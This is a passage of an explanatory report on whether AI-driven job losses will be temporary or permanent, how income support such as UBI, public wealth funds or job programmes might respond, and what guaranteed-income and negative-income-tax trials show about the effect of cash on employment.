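### Officials and economists who expect work to return

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said in 2025 that he did not expect "a giant wave of unemployment". He thought AI could replace parts of a job much more easily than the whole job (Struyk, *Trump AI czar hits back at 'doomer cult' and mass-unemployment fears*). He also argued that earlier technological revolutions had reduced the number of farmers without raising unemployment for long (Quartz, *Trump AI czar doesn't think the tech will lead to a 'giant wave of unemployment'*). Briggs said in the June podcast that he was "really not concerned" about permanent job losses over the long run.

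Gene Sperling, who directed the National Economic Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama, is less sure that markets will restore the jobs on their own. In *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, published in the journal *Democracy*, he plans for unprecedented job losses and at least some lasting fall in the demand for labour, but he rejects UBI. He thinks it undervalues the purpose and social contact that people get from work, pays the same to people who need help and people who don't, and does too little for the particular workers a new technology harms.

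Sperling would use the money to create jobs the country already needs, in childcare, school counselling and care for disabled and elderly people. Twenty million such jobs at 75,000 dollars each would cost 1.5 trillion dollars a year. He calculates that the government could add child payments, wage bonuses, and wage insurance or training for 50 million people, and still spend about 1 trillion dollars less than on a UBI.

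He also wants the tax system to favour companies that use AI to help workers. The United States taxes labour at about 26 percent and software and equipment at about 5 percent, according to research he cites by Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo. This gap gives companies a reason to automate even when a machine is barely better than a person. His model employer is IKEA, which used AI for routine call-centre work and retrained many of the staff as interior design advisers.

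Sperling's plan would keep people in work, but much of that work would last only as long as taxpayers funded it. If private demand for labour did not recover, his jobs programme would be as permanent as a UBI. Unlike a UBI, it would pay people to provide care and teaching.

### Two opposite policies from one forecast

Some people who expect displacement to be temporary conclude that governments can afford generous support. Paying 1.5 million displaced workers a year 2,500 dollars a month for six months would cost 22.5 billion dollars a year, while Sperling puts the cost of one prominent UBI proposal at over 3 trillion. Short spells out of work also leave little time for skills to fade or work norms to weaken. Jacobin's *The Solution to AI-Driven Job Displacement Is a Robust Welfare State* adds that moving workers between jobs can be a disaster in a country without strong public support. Sperling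 would offer wage insurance to all displaced workers, whatever the reason they lost their jobs. An earlier American programme helped only those who could prove that foreign trade had caused their job loss, and the investigations often delayed the help.

Others conclude the opposite, that governments should avoid creating a large programme for a temporary problem. A UBI would go to everyone, including the roughly nine in ten workers whom Briggs does not expect AI to displace, and it would continue after displaced workers had found jobs. By then households would have planned around the money, and politicians would find it hard to end the payments. Solon and Gramm distrust even transitional aid.

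Generous, temporary aid would satisfy the first group and much of the second if legislators could be trusted to let it expire, so the dispute is largely about politics. It is also about which mistake would be worse, because if displacement lasted longer than forecast, aid with a fixed end date would end while some people were still out of work.

### Could machines do the new jobs too?

Past recoveries depended on new tasks that machines could not do. A tractor could replace a farmhand, but it could not do the factory or office job he took next. AI might learn many new tasks as soon as they appear. In the invented economy above, if AI took eight of the ten new tasks, people would be left with 72 tasks and 90 million jobs, ten million short of full recovery.

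This objection weakens the argument from history, including the point that people had the same fears about automation in the 1960s. Goldman's economists accept a version of the objection. They doubt that unemployment would rise permanently "as long as human labor maintains a competitive advantage in certain aspects of production". AEI's article notes that the bank was forecasting the effects of AI that automates particular tasks, not AGI.

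One reply relies on comparative advantage, the principle that total output is higher when each producer does the work that requires giving up the least of other work. Suppose an hour of machine time can produce 100 contracts or 10 lessons, while an hour of human time can produce one of either. Although the machine is better at both, each lesson it produces means ten fewer contracts, while each lesson from a person means only one fewer. The economy therefore produces more if people teach and machines write contracts, and people have useful work as long as machine time is scarce.

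The work might not pay enough to live on, though. If a machine can produce 100 contracts an hour and each sells for 5 dollars, an hour of its time is worth 500 dollars. A lesson that takes the machine a tenth of an hour then costs 50 dollars, which is the most a human teacher can charge. If machines become so plentiful that an hour costs 20 dollars, that limit falls to 2 dollars. Some of what the teacher buys would become cheaper too, but probably not the rent. Comparative advantage is a good reason to expect that people will still have work, but it gives less support for expecting that they can live on the pay.

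The other reply is that customers sometimes want a person. Sperling doubts that many people would exchange a supportive teacher or a carer who hugs them for a machine that makes similar sounds. When customers are paying partly for human presence, a cheaper machine is not a full substitute, and the limit on wages in the teaching example no longer applies. Acemoglu agrees that consumers' preferences protect such jobs for now, but he thinks younger people are more open to dealing with AI. The million jobs in pet care, nail salons, tutoring and coaching also took 30 years to appear, whereas Briggs expects AI to displace 15 million workers in ten years.

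### What would count against the view

Supporters of this view expect a wave of layoffs, so a wave would not refute it, and neither would high unemployment during a recession. The lack of a wave so far does not confirm the view. Up to early 2026, US industries more exposed to AI had not lost noticeably more jobs than others, and Esposito and Zhang point out that this is consistent with both a slow transition and no effect at all.

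Stronger evidence against this view would be a fall in both real wages and the share of working-age people in paid jobs while the economy grew and companies were no longer adopting AI quickly. The unemployment rate alone might not show this, because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. The most direct evidence would be new industries that grew large while hiring very few people, because the reinstatement effect would have failed where economists most expect it.

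Official statistics are slow to record new kinds of work, and in Esposito and Zhang's gradual case hours take almost seven years to recover. A shortfall of jobs three years into the transition would therefore be weak evidence of permanent displacement. If the shortfall were still growing after ten years, it would be hard to call temporary.

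## The view that job loss may be permanent and income must come from elsewhere

If AI could do each new kind of work cheaply as soon as it appeared, displaced workers might never find jobs that pay enough to live on, and most of their income would have to come from elsewhere. The economists who have studied this outcome most closely think it is plausible enough to plan for, though they do not claim it is certain.

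### How demand for labour could fall for good

*Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022) describes how job loss might become permanent. Technology first lowers wages in some occupations while total output grows, just as automation has already lowered wages for many less-educated Americans. Machines then become able to do any job. Finally, they become so cheap that automating a job costs less than keeping a person alive. Korinek and Juelfs call this the economic redundancy of labour. People could still find work to do, but a competitive market would pay nobody enough to live on.

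Decades could pass between the last two steps. Suppose a machine that replaces one worker costs 1 billion dollars to use for a given period, the worker needs 1,000 dollars to live over that period, and the cost of the machine halves every two years. After about 40 years, the machine would cost less than the worker needs to live.

A few jobs that only people can do would not keep wages high enough to live on. Korinek and Juelfs imagine an economy that needs someone to switch the machines on every morning. Human labour is still essential there, but a second worker adds almost nothing, and with millions of applicants the wage falls below the cost of living. Comparative advantage also gives people useful work, but not necessarily a living wage.

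Some customers will prefer a human priest, judge or teacher, and Korinek and Juelfs call such work "nostalgic jobs". These jobs survive only if customers can tell a person from a machine, still want the person when the machine does better, and have enough income to pay. They can keep wages up across the economy only if there are enough of them.

The most direct challenge to the temporary view is that AI may be able to do the new jobs too. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, break jobs down into much smaller elementary tasks. Prompt engineering, or writing instructions for AI systems, was a new occupation made up of old tasks: deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the result and judging it. If AI can do every elementary task, it can also do any new job that combines them.

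### Output can grow while wages collapse

Korinek and Suh rank elementary tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines take over harder tasks as computing improves. Wages then depend mainly on whether machines can eventually do every task.

| Scenario | Assumption | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over a constant share of the remaining tasks each year, so some always remain | Grows at about the pace of the past century | Rise with output |
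| Baseline AGI | Machines can do every task within 20 years | Grows much faster | Collapse as full automation approaches |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do every task within five years | Grows faster still | Start to collapse in year 3 |
| Burst of automation | AI takes over many tasks quickly, but a long tail of harder ones remains | Grows | Collapse, then recover |

In the AGI scenarios, growth is roughly ten times as fast as under business as usual. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the scenarios, adds that labour and computing power earn equal returns after the collapse.

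Wages can collapse before machines are able to do every task if automation outpaces investment. Suppose machines become able to do 80 of 100 tasks almost at once, but companies have not yet built many machines. The other 20 tasks don't need everyone, so some people must compete with machines for the 80 and can earn only what a machine would cost. That competition also lowers pay for the other 20. As companies build more machines, the output of the 80 tasks becomes plentiful, and the 20 that still need people limit production. People move to those tasks and wages recover. If machines can do all 100 tasks, people have nowhere to move, and further investment doesn't restore their wages.

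These simulations work out the consequences of each assumption but don't test which is right. The main reason to expect the tasks to run out is that the human brain has finite computing capacity. Today's wages can't show which assumption is right, because in the model automation raises pay at first and lowers it only later.

Amodei makes long-term income support conditional on a large, permanent fall in demand for labour, which he does not forecast. In his June 2026 essay, he sees a "decent possibility" of lasting job loss, because AI imitates human thinking so broadly that such loss may be inherent in the technology. He calls such job loss undesirable and dangerous, and wants policy to slow it while society works out how people will find purpose. Anthropic's three-tier framework for job displacement takes the same conditional approach.

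### Why lost work would cost society less

Opponents of permanent support object that society loses whatever the recipients would have produced. The size of that loss depends on how much their work would be worth.

Suppose an insurance clerk produces 30 dollars' worth of work an hour, but her benefit shrinks as she earns, so each hour of work leaves her only 10 dollars better off. She values an hour of free time at 12 dollars, so she works less. For each hour she doesn't work, society loses 30 dollars of output and she gains free time worth 12. Now suppose AI can process the same claims for 3 dollars an hour. If she stops working, society loses only 3 dollars an hour and she gains the same free time, so forcing her to work would waste 9 dollars an hour.

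Korinek and Juelfs conclude that as machines produce more and wages fall, society should phase out work, beginning with the people who produce least and enjoy their jobs least. Welfare systems that require work from people with low productivity do the opposite. Korinek and Juelfs would prefer a UBI to benefits with work conditions, and point out that recipients who like working could continue to work for its own sake.

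On this view, lasting support might create dependence in the strict sense, but the lost work would not matter much to everyone else. Whether people would live well without work is a separate question.

The argument is weaker for work that keeps its value. If an hour of a nurse's work is still worth 40 dollars, society loses as much as it does now when she cuts her hours. Korinek and Suh find that when workers differ in skill, automation may leave a shrinking group with rising wages while the labour of most workers loses much of its market value. A UBI would go to both groups, and wage taxes to fund it would discourage work among the people whose work is most valuable.

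Wages can also understate what work is worth. Korinek and Juelfs mention social ties and political stability, which benefit people other than the worker, and daily structure, which workers may not appreciate until they lose it. These benefits could justify subsidising work, though Korinek and Juelfs conjecture that society would eventually find better ways to provide them.

A government could also mistake a temporary fall in wages for a permanent one, as in the burst scenario, where the slump looks permanent until wages recover. If the state promised the clerk a lifelong income during the slump and she let her skills fade, the work she gave up could be valuable again ten years later. The argument holds only if the value of her work stays low for as long as the payment affects what she does.

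### Cash, funds and accounts

Proposals for a permanent income differ in who owns the source of the money.

| Form | What each person gets | Source of the money | As the economy grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBI | A regular cash payment | Taxes | Falls behind unless the law raises it |
| Public wealth fund | A dividend from a fund the state holds for everyone | Returns on shares and other assets | Tends to rise with profits |
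| Capital account | Investments in the person's own name | A starting grant, then returns | Tends to rise with profits |

Amodei mentions universal basic income (UBI) and universal capital accounts. He suggests funding a UBI through taxes on relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax, and expects rapid growth to provide the tax base.

Elon Musk expects AI and robotics to make work optional in less than 20 years, with no poverty, no need to save and a "universal high income", according to Knight's (2026) article for BIEN, *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*. The remarks Knight quotes do not explain who would pay for this income. High output alone would not guarantee it, because in Korinek and Suh's scenarios output grows fastest when wages collapse.

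Knight reports that Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, told The Atlantic in May 2026 that he no longer believed fixed cash payments alone would be enough. He now favours public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", which would give citizens a stake in the wealth that AI produces. This is a smaller change than it sounds, because Altman had earlier proposed an American Equity Fund, financed by taxes on land and company valuations. Liu, in *Beyond Redistribution*, notes that the fund was projected to pay 13,500 dollars a year after ten years, and doubts that this would free anyone from having to work. A fund that made its payments from a 4 percent annual return would need 337,500 dollars of capital per person to pay that much, so a government would have to start building it long before the jobs disappeared.

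The economic case for shared ownership is that taxes on wages and on AI services may both come to raise little. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, argue that once AI can do every essential task, the scarce input will be physical capital such as chips and robots, and almost all income will go to its owners. Ownership is very unequal. They cite US Gini coefficients (0 means perfect equality and 1 means one person has everything) of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares. A tax on the use of AI models would help at first but eventually raise little. A UBI financed by taxes on capital could distribute income as equally as shared ownership, provided the payment kept pace with capital income and owners did not move their wealth abroad.

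Many countries would have trouble taxing the profits from automation to fund a permanent income. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Wossnig (2026) modelled countries that own AI and countries that import it. In the model, an importing country pays licence fees to foreign companies, whose owners gradually acquire about 70 percent of the country's capital stock. Corporate, robot and token taxes largely miss those fees, but a levy on AI revenue earned inside the country reaches them. A state that promises a UBI on too small a tax base falls into runaway debt. These results depend on the model's assumptions, but they suggest a serious gap in the case for permanent income, which is that the profits can arise in a different country from the one where workers lose their wages.

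### What German leaders said in autumn 2026

Wossnig counts the European Union among the importers. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, briefly proposed a levy close to the one in that model. In an interview published on 13 October, he called for taxing the "extremely high revenue" from AI and said growth in Germany should produce taxes there. The money would pay for retraining, for example in skilled trades or care. He gave no rate, tax base or timetable. *Wildberger und die KI-Steuer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that he retreated the same day, telling broadcasters he was not talking about new taxes. By late November he regarded an AI tax as only a long-term option, according to *Wildberger bremst Debatte um KI-Abgabe* (2026).

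He was similarly cautious about basic income. In March he said that an unconditional basic income could be part of the answer to AI. In October he dropped the term because of its associations but still wanted to examine the idea, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen*. He expected more employment in the long run, but in different jobs. He said that companies that grow with AI were currently adding jobs, but he would not guarantee that this would continue.

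At the government's Digital Summit, a journalist asked Chancellor Friedrich Merz whether Germany would need a basic income if AI destroyed jobs. Merz said he had always been reserved about the idea and saw many disadvantages. He added that AI would change work so fundamentally that the country would have to think about many of these issues in the coming years. The headline of Walsroder Zeitung's *KI frisst Arbeitsplätze* (2026) describes this as a hint of sympathy, which is a generous reading of his answer.

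Neither man predicted a permanent fall in the demand for labour. Nahles also forecast that roughly as many jobs would appear as disappear, in Rhein-Zeitung's *Nahles* (2026), published on 10 November. Wildberger proposed using the tax to retrain people for other work, which fits the temporary view.

### Is a dividend a form of dependence?

Supporters of shared ownership often say that a dividend is fundamentally different from welfare. Mureithi contrasts a basic income that compensates people for lost jobs with one that gives everyone a share of the wealth AI creates.

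Under the strict definition, the source of the money makes little difference. A dividend of $1,000 a month has the same income effect as a UBI of the same size, and neither shrinks as the recipient earns more. Korinek and Juelfs combine income from machines, land, capital and benefits into a single term in their model, and people in the model work less when that income rises. If a lasting UBI made people less likely to work later, an equally large and reliable dividend should do the same.

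People might feel less ashamed to receive a dividend than a welfare benefit, since few people call shareholders dependent. But if stigma keeps people working, as in the Lindbeck model, a dividend could reduce work more than the benefit would.

Ownership could still give people more control over their income, depending on what they are allowed to do with their shares. Growiec and colleagues argue that people must not be able to sell or accumulate shares, because ownership would otherwise become concentrated again. A ban on selling would make a share more like a pension right than ordinary property.

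### Political dependence on whoever pays

People who agree that permanent support may be necessary also worry that relying on it would weaken the public's political power. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this danger the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse. Governments that live on oil revenue need productive taxpayers less and often invest less in their people. In essays published in 2025, Drago and Laine argue that states and companies would likewise lose their reasons to invest in people if AI did the work. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that institutions serve people partly because they need human labour and cooperation, so people could lose influence step by step as AI replaces them, without anyone seizing power.

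Recipients would keep their votes but lose other forms of pressure, since a strike by people whose work nobody needs would not hurt any employer. This concern is almost the reverse of the fear that claimants will outvote everyone else.

A UBI could shrink relative to average income without anyone openly cutting it. Growiec and colleagues expect owners of capital to lobby for a UBI that grows more slowly than their profits. A UBI of $24,000 a year would be 30 percent of an average income of $80,000. If the UBI then rose by 2 percent a year and average income rose by 10 percent, the UBI would be less than 7 percent of average income after 20 years.

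Some supporters expect companies to defend the payments because they need customers. Knight quotes the former US labour secretary Robert Reich making this argument. Korinek and Juelfs think the economics behind it is wrong, because companies can sell to other companies that are building more machines and to people who live on capital income. An economy can therefore grow even if most people have little to spend.

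Liu objects that a tax-financed UBI leaves companies in control of technology and makes the state pay for the consequences. Companies may automate more aggressively if they know the state will compensate displaced workers. She would give workers a say through unions, employee ownership and bargaining across whole industries. But unions get much of their power from the ability to withhold work, so they would have to win those rights while employers still needed their members.

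One reply to the fear of political dependence is to make the payment a legal right, with a formula that ties it to capital income. A legislature could repeal that right if it rested on an ordinary law, but retired people show that voters who no longer work can protect their benefits. They are an imperfect precedent, because they live in economies that still need workers, and those workers expect to retire too.

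The other reply is to give people shares in companies, so that they receive dividends. Dividends would not need a new vote in every budget, and in many countries the constitution protects property better than benefits. Who controls the shares matters as much as who receives the dividends. If the government votes the shares in a public wealth fund, it controls both the payments and part of the companies. Individual accounts would spread those votes among millions of people, who might rarely coordinate how they vote.

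Both replies work best if people secure their rights before they lose their bargaining power, but Amodei's condition would delay long-term income support until job losses had proved large and permanent. Shared ownership could ease that conflict. Growiec and colleagues cite research by Korinek and Lee Lockwood that treats broad ownership of AI companies as insurance against uncertainty. The shares would pay large dividends if AI transformed the economy. Otherwise, dividends would stay small and most people would still live mainly on their wages.

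## Whether cash reduces work, and whether the length of the promise matters

Unconditional cash makes some people work less. In the most thorough American trial, $1,000 a month for three years lowered the share of people with a job by about four percentage points. Researchers know much less about how people would respond to a payment for life, which a permanent loss of work might require.

### The OpenResearch trial

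From November 2020 to October 2023, two non-profit organisations in Texas and Illinois gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month with no conditions. A control group of 2,000 people received $50 a month. Participants were assigned to the groups at random, so a later difference in work between the groups is probably due to the money. OpenResearch led the study, which Sam Altman helped to fund.

Participants were low-income adults aged 21 to 40. Their household income had averaged about 29,900 dollars a year, so the payment raised it by 40 percent. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, followed both groups through surveys, employers' reports to state agencies and time diaries on a phone app. They revised their results in January 2026.

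| Outcome | Recipients compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Share in work | 4.1 percentage points lower |
| Hours worked | 1 to 2 a week fewer |
| Own income, leaving out the payment | About 1,800 dollars a year lower |
| Household income, leaving out the payment | About 3,200 dollars a year lower |
| Average spell without a job | 0.8 months longer than the control group's 7.8 |
| Job quality | No measurable difference |
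| Well-being | Higher in the first year, no clear difference after that |

An earlier version of the paper reported a 3.9-point fall in employment. The new figure combines surveys, which alone give a fall of 2.3 points, with employers' records, which alone give 6.6. The records miss some contract and gig work, but Vivalt and colleagues found no sign that recipients had moved into it. Allowing for chance, the true fall could be from about 1 to 7 points.

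Recipients and their partners cut their work hours by roughly the same amount. For every dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 28 cents.

Supporters of guaranteed income hoped that people would use the money to hold out for better jobs, retrain or start businesses. Vivalt and colleagues asked about 35 aspects of job quality and found no improvement. They ruled out an average wage gain of more than 58 cents an hour. Recipients showed more interest in starting a business, but the number who did so didn't clearly rise. Younger recipients may have studied a little more, though that result could be due to chance. Recipients spent most of their extra time on leisure and didn't spend noticeably more time on childcare.

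The fall in work grew during the second and third years, as the dependence view predicts. It then seemed to shrink as the payments neared their end, though the quarterly estimates are too imprecise to prove this. Recipients were also doing more to look for a job by then, and people who had lost the habit of working would probably not have responded so quickly.

### Why the average of 30 trials shows a gain

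American cities and charities have run many other pilots, and most were much smaller. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, counted 122 that began between 2017 and 2025 and paid out $481 million. Only 30 assigned people at random and published results on employment. On average, those 30 trials raised the share of people in work by 0.8 percentage points. The four with at least 500 recipients lowered it by an average of 3.2 points.

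| Trial | Recipients | Monthly payment | Change in share employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles (BIG:LEAP) | 3,202 | 1,000 dollars | −4 points |
| Chelsea, Massachusetts | 1,067 | 400 dollars or less | +0.2 points |
| OpenResearch | 1,000 | 1,000 dollars | −4.1 points |
| Compton, California | 695 | About 450 dollars | −5 points |

Results from small trials can vary widely by chance, and half of the 30 trials had 151 recipients or fewer. If a trial has 150 recipients and 175 controls, and about half of each group works, its estimate of the effect on employment has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points in either direction. A true fall of 3 points could look like a gain of 8 or a loss of 14. The published results range from a loss of 18.9 points to a gain of 20. A simple average also gives a trial with 100 recipients the same weight as the larger one in Los Angeles.

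But chance errors should mostly cancel out across many trials. The 26 smaller trials average a gain of about 1.4 points. That would be unlikely if the true effect in all of them were a loss of 3 points, so some of the gap must have a cause other than chance.

One possible explanation is attrition, the loss of participants who stop answering surveys. It averaged 37 percent in the trials where it can be calculated. Suppose 75 of 150 recipients have jobs at the end of a trial, but 22 of the workers and 33 of the jobless have stopped replying. Among those who still answer, 53 of 95, or 56 percent, have jobs. If half the control group also has jobs, and it loses workers and jobless people at the same rate, the trial will show a gain of 6 percentage points even though the cash helped nobody find work. The bias would run the other way if busy workers were more likely to stop replying, and few trials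 have the employer records needed to check.

The true effects may also differ. Many small pilots paid about 500 dollars a month, often to very poor mothers, and a modest sum might pay for the childcare or car repair that makes a job possible. Corinth and Mayhew found no strong link between the results and most characteristics of the participants, but the estimates were so noisy that they could easily have missed one.

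The four largest trials deserve more weight, though size alone does not make a trial reliable, and the Los Angeles trial lost 55 percent of its original sample. Without it, the other three still show an average fall of about 3 points. The best reason to expect a moderate fall is the OpenResearch trial, which kept almost all its participants and could compare their answers with employers' records.

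### Before-and-after figures

*Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (September 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that cash "strengthens—not undermines—employment". It reviews more than 40 pilots and was published by the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group that funded some of the early pilots. Full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60 percent of the programmes with relevant results. In a Seattle pilot, employment rose from 37 percent at the beginning to 66 percent at the end.

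A rise like the one in Seattle does not show what the cash did, because many recipients might have found work anyway. In the OpenResearch surveys, the share of people in work among the controls, who received only 50 dollars a month, rose from 59 percent before the trial to an average of 74 percent during it. Among recipients, it rose from 58 percent to about 72 percent. The cash slightly reduced employment, even though the share of recipients in work rose by about 14 points.

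The memo also includes results from randomised trials, some of which are compatible with Corinth and Mayhew's. In Ithaca, New York, for example, the memo reports a 10-point rise in full-time work among recipients, while Corinth and Mayhew list no effect on the share with any job. Both could be true if part-time workers moved to full-time jobs.

The Economic Security Project adds that people who cut their hours often gave up a second or third job to spend time with their children. It cites single parents in the OpenResearch trial, who became less likely to hold two jobs. That may be right for single parents, but across the trial's whole sample the fall in work came mainly from people leaving their main job.

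### What the estimate implies for other payments

To compare payments of different sizes, economists use an income elasticity, which is the percentage change in employment divided by the percentage change in income. Corinth and Mayhew calculate an elasticity of −0.18 for the OpenResearch trial, and the four largest trials have the same average. The payment raised income by 40 percent, so the fall in employment is:

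−0.18 × 40% = −7.2%

About seven of every 100 people who would otherwise have had a job would not have one. Since 58 percent of recipients worked before the trial, their employment rate would be roughly 4 percentage points lower.

This is a stronger response than most earlier research suggests. A review for the Congressional Budget Office, which Corinth and Mayhew cite, puts the elasticity between −0.1 and 0. At −0.1, the same payment would lead four workers in 100 to stop working. A few studies find much larger effects, including a study of the expanded US child tax credit in 2021 that estimated an elasticity of −0.5 for low-income parents of young children.

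An elasticity is less reliable for payments much larger than those in the trials. A payment that doubled a household's income would reduce employment by 18 percent by the same arithmetic. The true response could be larger, because people can stop working completely only once the payment covers their rent.

### How a short trial can mislead

If a permanent payment has a bigger income effect than a short one, as Burtless expects, a three-year trial will understate the permanent effect. While the first American trials were under way, Metcalf (1971) calculated the size of this error in *Making Inferences from Controlled Income Maintenance Experiments*. His model assumes that people plan over their whole lives and can save and borrow freely, so they save part of a three-year payment and spread the extra spending and time off over many later years.

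In this model, the permanent income effect is 1 + R times the effect in the trial, where

R = [1 − (1 + r)^(1−N)] / r

N is the number of three-year periods in the person's planning horizon, and r is the interest rate over three years. If the horizon is 30 years and the interest rate is 10 percent a year, N is 10, r is about 0.33 and R is about 2.8. If a trial cut work by one hour a week, a permanent payment would then cut it by about 3.8 hours.

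The correction depends on how much people save. If they spread their spending evenly over time, they save a share R/(1 + R) of a temporary payment, which is 74 percent in this example. The permanent effect then equals the trial's effect divided by the share they do not save. Participants in a three-year German trial saved about a third of their payments (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, *Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen*). OpenResearch recipients saved almost nothing by the main estimate and about 15 percent by the most optimistic one.

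| Share of the payment saved | Where it applies | Permanent effect, as a multiple of the trial's |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | OpenResearch, main estimate | 1.0 |
| 15% | OpenResearch, highest estimate | 1.2 |
| 33% | German trial | 1.5 |
| 74% | The 30-year example | 3.8 |

Vivalt and colleagues calculate that if recipients had planned as the standard theory assumes, they would have saved about 90 percent of the money and spent only 95 dollars a month more than the control group. Recipients in fact spent nearly all of it as it arrived, so the correction for saving may be small for poor households.

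Even if people save little of a temporary payment, its length could still affect whether they work. A nurse's aide might spend the whole payment each month and still keep her job, because she knows the money will stop and fears that a gap in her work record would make it hard to return. If the payment lasted for life, she would have less reason to stay. Metcalf acknowledges that his model leaves out such costs of changing jobs. The model also leaves out social norms, which in Lindbeck's theory shift only after many people have stopped working. A trial that pays a few hundred people scattered across a city could not produce that shift.

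Short trials can also overstate the fall in work when they test a benefit that shrinks as earnings rise. Suppose a worker normally gains 20 dollars from an hour's work, but only 10 during a three-year trial of such a benefit. An hour off costs the worker less during the trial than afterwards, so there is a reason to take time off then and work more later. Under a permanent scheme the gain would stay at 10 dollars, and there would be no advantage in taking time off early. The trial therefore overstates the substitution effect but understates the income effect, and it could overstate or understate the total fall in work. Unconditional cash has only an income effect, so a short trial of it is more likely to understate the fall.

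### The negative income tax trials of the 1970s

The main older evidence comes from trials of a negative income tax, a benefit that shrinks as earnings rise. The United States ran four between 1968 and 1982. According to the economist Munnell, the largest, in Seattle and Denver, enrolled 4,800 families. Canada ran another in Manitoba from 1974 to 1978.

For decades, reviewers thought that only the Seattle and Denver trial had clearly reduced work. The economists Chris and Craig Riddell have since found serious faults in the data. *Welfare versus Work under a Negative Income Tax* (Riddell and Riddell, 2024) concludes that random assignment failed in Seattle and in Gary, Indiana, where the families who would receive payments differed from the control group before the payments began.

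Local job losses may explain why. Aircraft manufacturing collapsed in Seattle around the start of the trial, and unemployment there peaked at 14 percent in 1971. All the control couples had enrolled by December 1970, but half of the families due to receive payments joined between August and October 1971. They earned much less at the start, so in a simple comparison the effect of the aircraft layoffs could look like an effect of the payments. In Gary, the steel industry collapsed while families were still enrolling.

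Riddell and Riddell (2025), in *What Did We Learn from the North American Income Maintenance Experiments?*, set those two cities aside and recalculated the results for couples with children. Earlier researchers had left about half of the New Jersey families out of their analysis. In Manitoba, officials had never digitized many of the paper records, and adding them enlarged the sample by 65 percent.

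| Trial | Women's hours | Women in work | Men's hours | Men in work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denver | −21% | −22% | −10% | −6% |
| Manitoba | −26% | −17% | −8% | −5% |
| New Jersey and Pennsylvania | −36% | −32% | No clear change | No clear change |

These reductions are much larger than researchers once generally accepted. The percentages for women are large partly because few of them had jobs to begin with. Women worked about one and a half to three fewer hours a week, which is close to the OpenResearch result or somewhat above it. The negative income tax also reduced how much people gained from each extra hour of work, so in theory its effect should be larger.

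Some single mothers worked more under the negative income tax, which took away less of each extra dollar earned than ordinary welfare did. Welfare at the time took 67 cents in the United States and nearly the whole dollar in Manitoba. Riddell and Riddell (2021), an earlier version of the 2024 study, estimates that Denver mothers who had been on welfare increased their hours by around 35 percent, while those who had been working cut theirs by around 10 percent. The effect of a new payment therefore depends on what it replaces. Unconditional cash might lead a displaced worker to work more if it replaces a benefit that falls steeply as earnings rise, even if the same cash would lead someone with a job to work less.

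### Comparing shorter and longer promises

The Seattle and Denver trial is one of the few that promised similar families payments for different lengths of time. Most received them for three years and about a quarter for five. The original analysis found that couples promised five years of payments cut their work significantly more than those promised three. Stephens (2007), in *Are There Treatment Duration Differences*, took better account of a job training scheme that ran alongside the payments. The gap between the three-year and five-year groups then shrank by more than half for men and was no longer statistically significant, and it almost disappeared for women.

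This is weak evidence that duration doesn't matter. At an interest rate of 10 percent, five years of payments are worth about one and a half times as much as three. If a three-year promise cut work by 1.3 hours a week through the income effect, a five-year promise should in theory cut it by about two hours, and a difference that small is hard to detect.

Officials also promised about 150 Denver families 20 years of payments. In the online appendix to their forty-year follow-up of the trial, Price and Song (2025) note few significant differences between this group and the other families. But the group was small, and almost all of its members had moved from the control group partway through the trial. The government also ended their payments early, so any doubts they had about the promise may have been justified.

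A trial in Kenya by the charity GiveDirectly allows a cleaner comparison. It promised some villages a small monthly income for two years and others the same income for twelve. After roughly two years, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues found no overall fall in work in either group, although people moved from wage jobs into self-employment. Both groups had received about the same amount by then, so any difference between them should reflect how long they expected the payments to last. Most of the villagers were very poor, however, and could use the cash to stock a small shop. An American office worker who has lost her job to AI may have no comparable use for it.

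Germany's three-year trial paid a larger sum, 1,200 euros a month, to people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone, raising their income by 46 to 110 percent. Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025), in *Basic income and labor supply*, found no change in employment, though recipients reported working about 1.3 hours a week less. The trial had only 107 recipients, so it could not rule out an employment effect of up to 5 percentage points in either direction. The American elasticity of −0.18 implies that at least 8 percent of those in work would stop, which is probably more than the German data allow. None of the German recipients was unemployed at the start, and people with steady jobs may have more to lose by leaving them.

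Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil revenue for decades, with no end date. Bernhard and colleagues cite research by Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu that found no effect on employment and a rise of 1.8 percentage points in part-time work. Corinth and Mayhew cite another study that found elasticities of up to −0.18. The small size of the dividend helps reconcile the two results. In 2019 it was 1,606 dollars, or about 5 percent of a household income of 30,000 dollars. At an elasticity of −0.18, that would reduce employment by only about 1 percent. Dividend spending may also create enough local jobs to hide a fall that small.

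Lottery prizes can be large enough to last a lifetime. American winners reduce their earnings by 52 cents for each extra dollar of unearned income, according to research by Mikhail Golosov and colleagues that Corinth and Mayhew cite. OpenResearch households reduced theirs by 28 cents. The difference could mean that lasting wealth reduces work more than a three-year payment does. But the winners also tended to have higher incomes, and in both studies people with higher incomes cut back more. The 52-cent estimate also depends on an assumption about how winners spread their prize over the years, because the researchers could not observe their spending. Swedish lottery winners responded less than American winners did.

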